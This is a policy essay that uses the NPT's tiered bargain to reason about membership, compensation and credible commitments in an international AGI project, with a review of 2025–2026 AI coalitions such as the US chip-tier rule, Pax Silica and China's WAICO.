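Very few members have built nuclear weapons, but this alone doesn't prove that the treaty stopped them. Suppose 80 states have no interest in the bomb and all join, while 20 want it and half of them join. If the treaty has no effect, all 20 start weapons programmes. The treaty would still look extremely effective, because only 10 of its 90 members (11%) would have programmes, compared with all 10 outsiders.

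*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the fundamental problem in studying the treaty. Of the 13 statistical studies it counts, six linked membership to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with the problem by matching members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. They estimated each country's likelihood of joining in each year from features such as its rivalries. Among states at real risk of seeking a bomb, they put the yearly chance of pursuing one at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. If these were constant chances of starting a programme, about half of the non-members and 11% of the members would start one within ten years.

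Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide that. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. This is the best statistical evidence available, and it makes some real effect likely, but I would not rely on the exact size of the estimate.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. Some came close. Iraq employed 7,000 people on a secret programme that inspectors missed for nearly a decade, and American intelligence suspected that North Korea had extracted enough plutonium for a bomb or two before it left the treaty.

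### Payment and pressure

The treaty's own benefits were not enough for every state. Verdier models it as an offer from the nuclear powers to everyone else, in which the cost of accepting rises with a state's rivalry with its neighbours. Giving every state the same terms saves negotiation, but the founders then have to pay all of them as much as the most reluctant one requires. Suppose that ten states would give up the bomb for a benefit of 1, three would need 5, and one would need 20. A uniform offer that satisfies the first 13 costs

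13 × 5 = 65

A treaty worth 1 to each of them, with a side deal worth another 4 for each of the three, costs

13 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 25

plus the trouble of negotiating three deals. If the founders value each state's restraint at 12, the last state isn't worth its price, and they penalise it for staying out instead.

Verdier thinks the nuclear powers did roughly this. Mexico and Senegal joined on the treaty's terms alone, but South Korea needed a side deal. When it arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. Verdier then tested the model on the dates when up to 157 countries ratified. A lasting rivalry with another state lowered a country's rate of ratification by 41%, and a superpower's promise to defend the country raised it by 71%. But Latin American countries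 with an American guarantee were slower to join, which Verdier could not readily explain.

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) explains why rewards and pressure depend on each other. The superpowers could coerce a few states only because most complied willingly, and most did so because they expected the superpowers to stop the few. The United States and the Soviet Union also had to cooperate, since otherwise each could have let its own allies arm while the other restrained its allies. Coe and Vaynman think the two began to cooperate after seeing how independent France and China became once they had the bomb. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in Maddux's forum, is unconvinced, and puts more weight on Soviet fears of a nuclear West Germany and on the Soviet Union catching up with the American arsenal.

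The treaty did badly when suppliers competed. Verdier notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for 13 years from the late 1970s, and that fewer countries joined the treaty in that period. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that without a cartel, more suppliers enter the market and compete for buyers. After the Soviet collapse, hold-outs could no longer play one superpower against the other. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, argue that this greatly strengthened American efforts against proliferation.

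An American-led AGI project without China would be more like the competitive period. A country that refused the training ceiling could look to China for chips and models, so the core would have to offer more to compete. Punishing a breach would also matter for other states. Kaplow (2014) found, using data on nuclear violations, that a regime's record of compliance affects whether states comply later.

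### The lower tier's protest

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. The nuclear powers count this as progress under Article VI, but Verdier thinks the superpowers never kept their promise. The recent record is worse. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing*, President Trump declined a Russian offer to keep to the limits of the last major American–Russian arms treaty for another year and threatened to resume nuclear tests, while China is quickly expanding its arsenal.

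It is unclear whether this makes other states more likely to seek weapons. Scheinman (2021) describes a lasting split between governments that see slow disarmament as bad faith and those that blame it on relations between the great powers. Sweden's reasoning in 1963 suggests that a neighbour's plans can influence a state's decision more than the size of the American arsenal. But states can resent a bargain for decades without leaving it, and that resentment may make them less willing to accept stricter inspections.

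The lower tier once had some leverage because the NPT was due to run for 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Members still meet every five years to review the treaty, but it continues whatever the outcome.

In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its members, with no second tier. Rodriguez (2019) notes in *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation* that most of the treaty's supporters are low- and middle-income countries. More than 70 states have joined, but none of the nuclear-armed states it was meant to change has done so.

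The NPT review conference failed for the third time in a row on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 also broke down over a single regional issue (Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). Six months after the 2026 conference, members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, according to Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026).

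The dispute over Iran raises the difficult question of whether accepting inspection makes a lower-tier member safer. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, but a nuclear-weapon state and a state outside the treaty bombed sites that Iran, a lower-tier member, had opened to inspectors. North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not suffered such an attack.

### What would carry over to AGI

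The NPT separates the weapon from the useful technology. Members without nuclear weapons can still run reactors, make medical isotopes and even enrich uranium. A ceiling on AI training can't make that separation, because the same model may serve both purposes. States below the ceiling would be giving up both a weapon and a major industry.

The compensation would therefore have to be much larger. Suppose that giving up frontier training cost Brazil 1% of its national income, or about $22 billion a year, even after it had bought remote access. Under the formula in Intelsat for AGI, Brazil would receive about $200 million in a year when the project paid out $100 billion, less than a hundredth of its loss. A country with no prospect of a frontier industry would lose far less, and the treaty's terms alone might satisfy it, as they satisfied Senegal. The founders should expect to negotiate side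 deals with the others.

Middle powers would also gain less from their neighbours' restraint under an AGI agreement than they did under the NPT. Sweden worried about West Germany, which the NPT kept in the lower tier. A middle power in an AGI agreement might worry most about the core members, which would go on training larger models with everyone else's consent. Inspection would also offer less protection, because inspectors can weigh uranium but cannot yet reliably tell what a chip has computed.

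For the bargain to last, the core's duties would have to be as exact as everyone else's. A duty to "negotiate in good faith" should be replaced by one that inspectors can measure, such as a maximum size for the project's next training run, or a fifth of its computing time reserved for states in good standing from the day a model is released. The benefits promised to the lower tier should not be defined too narrowly. Article V of the NPT promised it cheap access to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, but these explosions turned out to be a bad idea, and the lower tier gained nothing from the promise. A share of computing time would keep its value even if nobody could predict what the AI would be good for.

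Members should also promise not to attack a declared data centre, by bombing or hacking, while its owner is admitting inspectors. The United States would probably want an exception for a state that is cheating. The treaty could limit that exception to cases where inspectors have found a breach and the state has refused to correct it.

To avoid another exemption like India's, the treaty could extend any benefit given to a hold-out to every state in good standing, with no extra duties. If the core sold advanced chips to a country training above the ceiling, it would have to let complying states buy the chips and train above the ceiling too. The core would therefore rarely grant exemptions. But it would also find it harder to bring a powerful hold-out partly under inspection, and partial inspection was the best reason for the Indian deal.

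The founders could improve on the NPT most easily by letting lower-tier members move up on the basis of their conduct, and never for having trained a large model. If they also wanted to give existing frontier developers a special status, they should set a cutoff date that has already passed, as the NPT did, because a future date would start a race to qualify.

The hardest term to secure is a penalty for the core. If inspectors found that the core had broken its promises, a majority of the lower tier could suspend the core's permission to start larger training runs, while the ceiling for everyone else stayed in force. The core would object that it could not pause while a rival outside the agreement kept training. The nuclear powers have long given a similar reason for keeping their weapons, and sometimes it is a good one. To answer this objection, the treaty could lift the suspension if inspectors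 or intelligence agencies showed that an outside programme had passed the ceiling. The core would have to publish enough evidence for the lower tier to check.

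## Keeping the promise of later entry credible and timely

The lower tier can penalise the core only while the core still needs something from it. The promise of later entry has the same weakness:

1. Before the project succeeds, the core needs outsiders to limit their own training, refrain from sabotage and keep supplying chips.
2. Afterwards it needs these things much less, and every new member takes votes and profits that the core could keep.
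3. No court or police force can make the core keep its word.
4. Outsiders can foresee all this when the core first asks for their restraint.

An outsider may therefore refuse to hold back even if the core sincerely intends to admit it.

### How a growing lead weakens the promise

The political scientist Fearon described the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A rising state may want to promise its neighbour that it will not exploit its future strength, because the promise could prevent an attack now. But once it is stronger, it will have good reason to demand more, so the neighbour may not believe the promise even if it understands the rising state's motives perfectly. In 1914, for example, Russia might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary that it would show restraint in the Balkans as the Russian army grew. Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously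 unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a deal fails when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides gain by agreeing rather than acting alone. Suppose AGI will be worth 100 to the core and a rival together. Today the core could secure 50 alone and the rival 30, so the surplus is 20. If success lets the core secure 90 alone, it will leave the rival no more than 10, whatever it promised, so the rival does better to refuse the deal and secure 30 now. If success raises the core's figure only to 65, it can still credibly promise the rival 30, because 35 remains.

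An outsider can use the earlier inequality, here without the costs. Suppose entry is worth 10 to it, being shut out is worth 0, and an independent programme is worth 4. If p is the chance that the core keeps its promise, the outsider waits only if

p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 > 4

or p is above 40%. As the core's lead grows, both p and the value of the independent programme fall. Some invented figures show the effect:

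| Core's lead | Value of an independent programme | Chance needed to justify waiting | Chance that the core keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4 | 40% | 70% |
| 18 months | 2 | 20% | 30% |
| Three years | 0.5 | 5% | 3% |

An outsider deciding today, when the lead is six months, still has an alternative worth 4, so it needs a 40% chance that the promise of entry will be kept. It would accept a promise that falls due soon, which has a 70% chance of being kept, but reject one that falls due when the lead is 18 months, which has only a 30% chance. If it has already waited that long, however, it needs only a 20% chance, so it stays in a bargain that it would have refused at the start.

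The best time to agree on terms for later entry is before anyone knows who will win the race to AGI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China might both agree in advance to share power, because a guaranteed 20% is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of everything. Once one side had won, it would no longer have this reason to share. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the opportunity may already be shrinking. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states falling behind may prefer to bargain early for a lasting balance of power, while they still have military and economic leverage.

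Letting outsiders inspect the core could also help. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that if rivals could fully observe a military investment before it took effect, they would deter it, and the commitment problem would never arise. An outsider that could watch the core's lead grow could restart its own programme in time. But inspectors can count chips much more easily than detect a better training method, so outsiders would see only part of the lead.

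### Accession times and AGI forecasts

A promise of later entry is worthless if AGI arrives first, even if the core members mean to keep it. Four accessions give an idea of how long entry takes.

| Applicant | Application to signing | Signing to entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, WTO (1986–2001) | 15 years 4 months | 1 month | 15 years 5 months |
| Croatia, EU (2003–2013) | 8 years 10 months | 19 months | 10 years 4 months |
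| Britain, CPTPP (2021–2024) | 2 years 5 months | 17 months | 3 years 10 months |
| Finland, NATO (2022–2023) | 7 weeks | 9 months | 10½ months |

Forecasts of AGI range from two or three years away to around 2040, though a few industry leaders say it is already here. Only Finland would have joined in time if AGI came 30 months after an application, while all but China would have if it came after 14 years. Even Finland's wait was longer than the seven-month American lead over China. If China paused its programme for as long as Finland waited, and the core kept its present pace, the gap would grow to more than 17 months.

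The table also shows which parts of the process an AGI project could shorten. Finland was already well prepared, so its delays came from politics. OSW's *Finland becomes NATO's thirty-first member state* (2023) recounts that Türkiye at first blocked even the start of talks. China joined the WTO just a month after signing, because existing members approve a newcomer's terms at a meeting and don't each have to ratify them.

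An AGI project could combine Finland's preparation with the WTO's final step. The founding treaty would fix the newcomer's rights, and a formula would set its subscription and votes, leaving nothing to negotiate. Inspectors would renew each associate's certificate every six months. The applicant's parliament would ratify in advance, on condition that the members agree. Entry might then take six weeks from the application, with two weeks for the inspectors to confirm that the certificate was still accurate, three for the members to vote, and one for the applicant to deposit its documents.

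Members could admit newcomers faster if their parliaments gave up separate votes on each one, but the US Senate might refuse. In that case, the founders could apply the new member's terms provisionally while parliaments ratified them. Governments applied GATT provisionally for 47 years. A state that wants to host a guarded copy of the model also needs a suitable data centre, and it should have one ready before it applies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that even the fastest-built frontier data centre took around four months.

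The treaty should also bring entry forward if the project advances faster than expected. A planned training run ten times larger than any before it would be a better trigger than a ruling by Forethought's expert committee that AGI has arrived, because by the time of that ruling the core might no longer need anyone else. All candidates that had met the conditions would become members at least 30 days before the run began, while their restraint still mattered. The core could evade this rule by making each run only nine times larger or by improving its algorithms instead, so the treaty would also need a calendar deadline.

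### Devices that could hold the core to its word

| Device | Who could defeat it | Cost in speed | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits from the start | The core, by stopping later ones | Little | Low for money; high for chips that a rival could use for training |
| Shares held in trust | The core, by ignoring or diluting them | Little | Almost none |
| Automatic entry | Whoever controls the certificate or the trigger | None; it saves time | The core cannot stop an applicant whose government turns hostile |
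| Data centres spread across members | The core, by building enough at home | Slower training between distant sites | More sites to guard |
| Split control of the weights | Enough key-holders acting together, or a thief who copies the weights during use | Key-holders must agree before the model can run | Stored copies are safer, but one missing part can stop the model |
| Shut-off rights | A state with secret chips or a way around the locks | Work stops during a dispute | A hacker might trigger the switch |
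| Interim rules with a fixed end date | The core, if the old rules continue when talks fail | Months of renegotiation | Little |

Early benefits help most if the core cannot take them back. Remote access can be taken back, as it was in June 2026, when Washington ended it overnight, citing national security (AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks or enforces agreed rules. A state with such chips could run the core's model privately, without being able to copy or alter it, and the core could not withdraw that access.

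Whether the promise can be made "irrevocably" depends on who controls the chips' software updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips might stop working unless they receive new software every three months or so, which would let whoever issues the software cut off a user. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that the chips accept only updates signed by all or most participating states, so the core could not rewrite the rules alone. But a state that had secretly found a flaw in the chips might withhold its signature to delay the repair. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, though early ones may be less secure.

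The founders could also put a state's shares in trust when the state becomes a candidate for membership. A trustee outside the core would transfer the shares to the state once inspectors certified it, so the United States could not keep it out by delaying the next sale of equity. Until then, the candidate would receive any profits paid on the shares. But if the core broke its promise, the trustee would hold only a legal claim on a project that the core controlled.

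A deposit that the core loses if it cheats would be a stronger commitment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers such an escrow as a way for the United States to reassure adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but identifies three difficulties. If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, the United States can wait until then to break its promise. A powerful country might also take the deposit back by force. And a sum that is large today may be trivial after AGI. A deposit of $100 billion outweighs a $50 billion gain from cheating, but is only 2% of a $5 trillion gain.

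Patell and Guest's most promising answer is to place American chips in a country where the United States has little control. The United States could use the chips remotely as long as it kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if it didn't. This deposit would need no return date and could grow with the project. Forethought's plan similarly puts half of the project's computers outside the United States. But all of those sites would be in founding countries, which might be willing to break a promise to an outsider together, so at least one large site should be in a country that is still waiting to join.

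The same gap affects split control of the weights. In Forethought's plan, two-thirds of the founders must agree to decrypt them, so six of the nine could run the model and shut everyone else out. Decryption also creates a complete copy, which whoever controls the building might steal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative in which two data centres hold different parts of the model and both must work on every answer. A site under international monitoring might run only one layer. Neither side could use the model alone, though a core with plenty of computers could probably train a replacement for the missing layer. If the connection between the data centres failed, nobody could use the model.

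A multilateral body could instead hold the decryption keys and release them only for approved uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this as a way to delay or control deployment, but not as a complete safeguard. The arrangement would suit a promise of entry fairly well, because the body could withhold the keys to the next model until the core had admitted the candidates it had promised to admit. The core would have to accept that its best model might go unused while a rival caught up.

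Shut-off rights would let members stop one another's computers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how each bloc of states could disable much of the others' computing power by withholding an operating licence. The paper predicts that blocs would use this power rarely, mainly as leverage to make a leader slow down or share. Candidates would need a share of the power themselves, because a switch held by a founder would not protect them. The leader could escape by building chips without the locks, but that would take time and others might notice. A more ordinary risk is that members might use the power in unrelated disputes, such as threatening to switch off hospitals' AI in a disagreement over fishing. To limit this, the treaty could require two blocs to act together on any shutdown and exempt computers that run only approved models.

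A fixed date for new rules worked for Intelsat's smaller members partly because both sides expected the American lead to shrink. In an AGI project the lead may grow, so the date must come early. Forethought's draft allows its interim arrangements to last up to five years after AGI, by which time the core might have no reason to concede anything. A date two years after signature would be safer. The treaty should also specify what happens if the talks fail, because the core can refuse every proposal if the old rules continue, but has a reason to settle if its permission for larger training runs lapses.

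### A core that can break any promise

A sceptic can object that all these devices fail when they matter most, because a core given overwhelming power by AGI can seize the trust, retake the data centres and ignore the treaty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which alone develops superintelligence would gain such power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states would do better to cooperate than to race, but that no realistic commitment can change their incentives when survival is at stake. The devices would also tend to fail together, because a core strong enough to defeat one could probably defeat the others.

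No answer covers a core that is certain to become all-powerful and wants to exploit it. But outsiders don't have to be sure of the core's good behaviour to accept an offer. In the earlier example, entry was worth 10 and an independent programme 4. Suppose the core hands over 3 of the 10 on the day the outsider accepts limits, in a form that it cannot take back. The outsider now accepts if

3 + p × 7 > 4

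so p need only be above 14%, instead of 40%.

Reputation may supply part of that 14%. The core will have made promises to dozens of states, and breaking one would make the rest less likely to trust it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* treats reputation as the main reason to comply when states can't switch off each other's chips, but notes that reputation's value depends on continued trade between states with and without advanced AI. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might stop caring what others thought. They still expect breaking a promise to have some downside, since a country that could grow rich with willing partners may not want to rule over frightened ones. A change of government is another risk, because the leaders who signed may be out of office when entry falls due. After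 an election, chips already abroad would be a more reliable guarantee than the previous leaders' reputation.

Mutual dependence could last longer than the sceptic assumes. No country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, so even after AGI the core might need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for years. During that time, suppliers could insist on entry for themselves and perhaps for others. A state with nothing to withhold should ask for more of its benefits at the start, even if the total is smaller. If its own programme is worth 4, it does better to accept an offer of 5 today than a promise of 10 that the core has a 30% chance of keeping, because that promise is worth only 3 on average.

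## Testing whether tiers win outsiders in today's AI coalitions

Governments have already begun sorting one another into tiers over AI. The arrangements of 2025 and 2026 deal with chip exports, supply chains and governance. None is a joint AGI project, and none requires its members to guard model weights or stay below a compute threshold. These arrangements offer some evidence of how outsiders react when a stronger country ranks them, invites them or tells them to choose, but they can't show whether a state would give up frontier training for membership in an outer tier.

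### The chip tiers of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the US Commerce Department published a rule that sorted foreign buyers of AI chips into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. About two dozen states under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy practically none. The other 120 or so countries, in the middle tier, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. A government could double its quota by aligning its export controls and security with American ones, but it would have stayed in the middle tier.

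At the training speed assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s would take about 19 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the quotas would have slowed a determined government but not stopped it. Approved cloud companies from the United States and the top tier could build beyond the quota if they kept no more than 7% of their AI computing in any one middle-tier country. Such a country could therefore host very large data centres if a foreign company owned them.

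The rule split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle. Two European commissioners complained the day it came out, arguing that selling chips to the EU was an opportunity for the United States and no threat to its security. Poland, which hosts American troops, and Switzerland also objected. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Among other reasons, the Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

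The protests may not have been decisive, since Nvidia and Microsoft had also lobbied against the rule and the new administration disliked the burden it put on American companies. Still, the middle-tier states that waited did well. In the week of the withdrawal, Reuters reported a preliminary deal under which the United Arab Emirates, a middle-tier country, could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Its basic quota had allowed a tenth of that number over three years. A government that had hurried to meet the conditions for a doubled quota would have been working toward a much smaller allowance.

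### The layers of Pax Silica

The Trump administration launched its own coalition, Pax Silica, on 12 December 2025 to make the supply of minerals, energy and chips for AI less dependent on China. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven countries that signed the coalition's declaration at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories. Two other texts, one with more signatories than the declaration and one with fewer, now give the coalition roughly three layers.

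| Text | Signatories | Benefits | Duties | Rule for moving inward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | Plans for joint research, investment and wider access to computing | Support for light regulation | None |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | About 25 | Shared investment projects; an effort to give "trusted partners" access to AI technology | Fewer "excessive dependencies"; cooperation in enforcing technology controls | None |
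| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | A part in five planned working groups | Joint protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure | None announced |

The outermost text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is the easiest to sign. In it, governments "support", "aim", "plan" and "seek", but never promise a sum, a date or a change in the law. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is slightly firmer. Its signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners "the full stack of technological advancements" behind the AI economy, and it names frontier models. But it doesn't define a trusted partner, and it has no procedure for joining, leaving or settling a dispute. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information calls the declaration "non-binding" in its *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

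The San Francisco text gives more detail on what needs protecting. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two categories: technology whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state military, intelligence or economic advantages, and infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of their own national controls. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), so any real duties would have to come later from the working groups or national law.

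India is the clearest case of a country moving inward. It was absent from the launch, and some Indians worried that it had missed its chance to shape chip supply chains. The American ambassador announced in January 2026 that India would be invited, and it signed in February (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). By November it was in the inner group of ten. The other nine were the coalition's first nine members, according to the list from Hudson Institute (2026), and they signed at an event called a "Founders Retreat". Membership in the inner group therefore seems to depend on when a country joined and on American invitations. India passed no published test, so other governments can't learn from its example how to move inward.

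Five of the United States' nine partners in that inner group (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) were in the middle tier under the 2025 chip rule. Canada, which was in the top tier, is not a member of Pax Silica. A state's rank can change that much within two years when one government alone decides it, so an applicant to an AGI project would have good reason to want its status written into a treaty.

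The benefits have been slow to arrive. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, could not establish in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) how much of it Congress had approved or anyone had spent. A second project, Pax Pass, would speed up processing for partners that ship AI goods through Panama. The State Department described a commitment of up to $50 million for the cargo system, but the public grant listing showed total funding of $0. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an article for the think tank ORF America, Bean supports the coalition but finds few tangible results and wants firm investments by its first anniversary this month.

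The United States also withheld AI models that members might have expected to get. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted nine new parties to the declaration at the June summit. Washington's ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models was still in force then, and it applied to members too. A State Department representative told The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that protecting critical technology and ensuring American dominance "are not mutually exclusive". That may be true, but it gives partners little idea of what signing entitles them to.

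### The organisation in Shanghai

China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance for the benefit of all humanity. The ministry's summary mentions no tiers, voting rule or conditions for entry. Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that twelve of the founders are Asian and ten are African. The rest include the Latin American countries Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, and the European countries Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

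More countries followed within weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By mid-August the total was 38. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a personal post that relays a Foreign Ministry briefing, reports that it was still 38 in November, when China ratified the agreement. The ministry's spokesman invited more countries to join and called all 38 "founding members", apparently including Vietnam, which signed two weeks late.

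Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO rests on an agreement that governments ratify. This gives it a firmer legal basis, but it is not yet much of a working organisation. The spokesman described China as taking the lead in ratifying, but still spoke of getting WAICO up and running. It plans to focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in poorer countries. Apart from China, none of the signatories named so far has a company near the frontier of AI, so WAICO can give out founders' titles freely without exposing many secrets or diluting anyone's control of a model.

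### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July. It had good reasons to want both, since it sits between Russia and China and has long dealt with rival powers without committing itself to any of them. Its minerals also make it valuable to Washington. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that the country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactor operators.

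In August Reuters obtained a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft stated that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that countries could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. It didn't name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways" (AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both coalitions.

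The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when or in what form the State Department meant to send it. The department declined to comment on leaked documents and had not publicly adopted the position by 21 August. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) described growing pressure on the country to choose. American diplomacy soon looked friendlier. Six members of the US House of Representatives met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in Astana on 25 August (The Times of Central Asia, *Bipartisan U.S. Congressional Visit Highlights Expanding Partnership with Kazakhstan*, 2026). In September the American consul general said in an interview that relations were stronger than ever (Kemelova, *‘Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,’ US Consul General Says*, 2026).

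China's unchanged count in November suggests that Kazakhstan has not left WAICO, and no American expulsion is publicly known. Washington may have decided that the uranium mattered more than the principle, or it may be pressing Astana in private. If it has dropped the matter, other governments could conclude, as they did from India's nuclear exemption, that a country with something scarce can ignore a rule meant for everyone.

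The letter also conflicted with Pax Silica's own plans. Washington was preparing to tell its partners that they could not belong to both coalitions, but it also planned to extend a Pax Silica benefit to Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO. Bean notes that the second phase of the shipping project includes Indonesia, which has not joined Pax Silica.

### Who was persuaded

Many states have joined these coalitions, but it is hard to find one that has publicly given anything up to do so. The texts do not call for members to close a programme, accept inspections or cancel a contract. Some signatories may have made concessions in the separate bilateral agreements that Washington negotiates with each partner, and those agreements would be better evidence than the declarations.

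Joining is also weak evidence that tiers attract outsiders when the newcomer is already an ally. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain were American allies for decades before Pax Silica existed, and would probably have signed most agreements of this kind. Davis's research on international organisations would predict this. India and Kazakhstan are better evidence, since neither is an American treaty ally. India seems to have cared about being left out, so the offer probably did influence it. Kazakhstan hedged by accepting the American offer and then the Chinese one. Indonesia may get some of the same benefits by signing only one.

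Bahrain signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June but, unlike its neighbours Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, did not join Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Without published entry criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether Bahrain failed a test, declined an offer or never received one. Canada attended the launch as a guest, along with Taiwan and the EU, NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports. The EU has since signed, and Bean counts Taiwan as part of the grouping, but critics still complain that Canada and Mexico are missing, and neither country has a published condition to meet. The Poles could read and protest their exclusion under the 2025 chip rule because it was written into law. Leaving exclusion unwritten, as Pax Silica does, causes less offence but gives Canada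 no way to appeal.

The hardest outsiders to win over are rivals with frontier programmes, and neither coalition has won one over. China is outside Pax Silica, and the United States is outside WAICO. Since neither coalition limits what its leader may train, their growth has not slowed the race between the two countries.

### Washington, Beijing and the countries between them

American officials present Pax Silica as an alternative to regulation. At the June summit Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the coalition, said that governments should approach AI mainly through "the lens of opportunity". Four months earlier, at a summit in India, the American delegation had rejected global governance of AI "for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In this account,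 a country becomes sovereign in AI by acquiring advanced technology, preferably American, and the coalition keeps that technology away from adversaries.

Beijing also promises countries sovereignty. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, quotes a Chinese position paper from July saying that all countries may "independently choose" how they develop AI. After the San Francisco signing, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman called AI the common wealth of humanity and warned against closed, exclusive circles, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), an automated Chinese news report. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. The complaint is partly justified, since the innermost group is small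 and has no rule for admitting members. But in August Beijing was itself considering limits on foreign access to its leading models, and WAICO's founding members are no more guaranteed access to those models than Pax Silica's members are to Fable.

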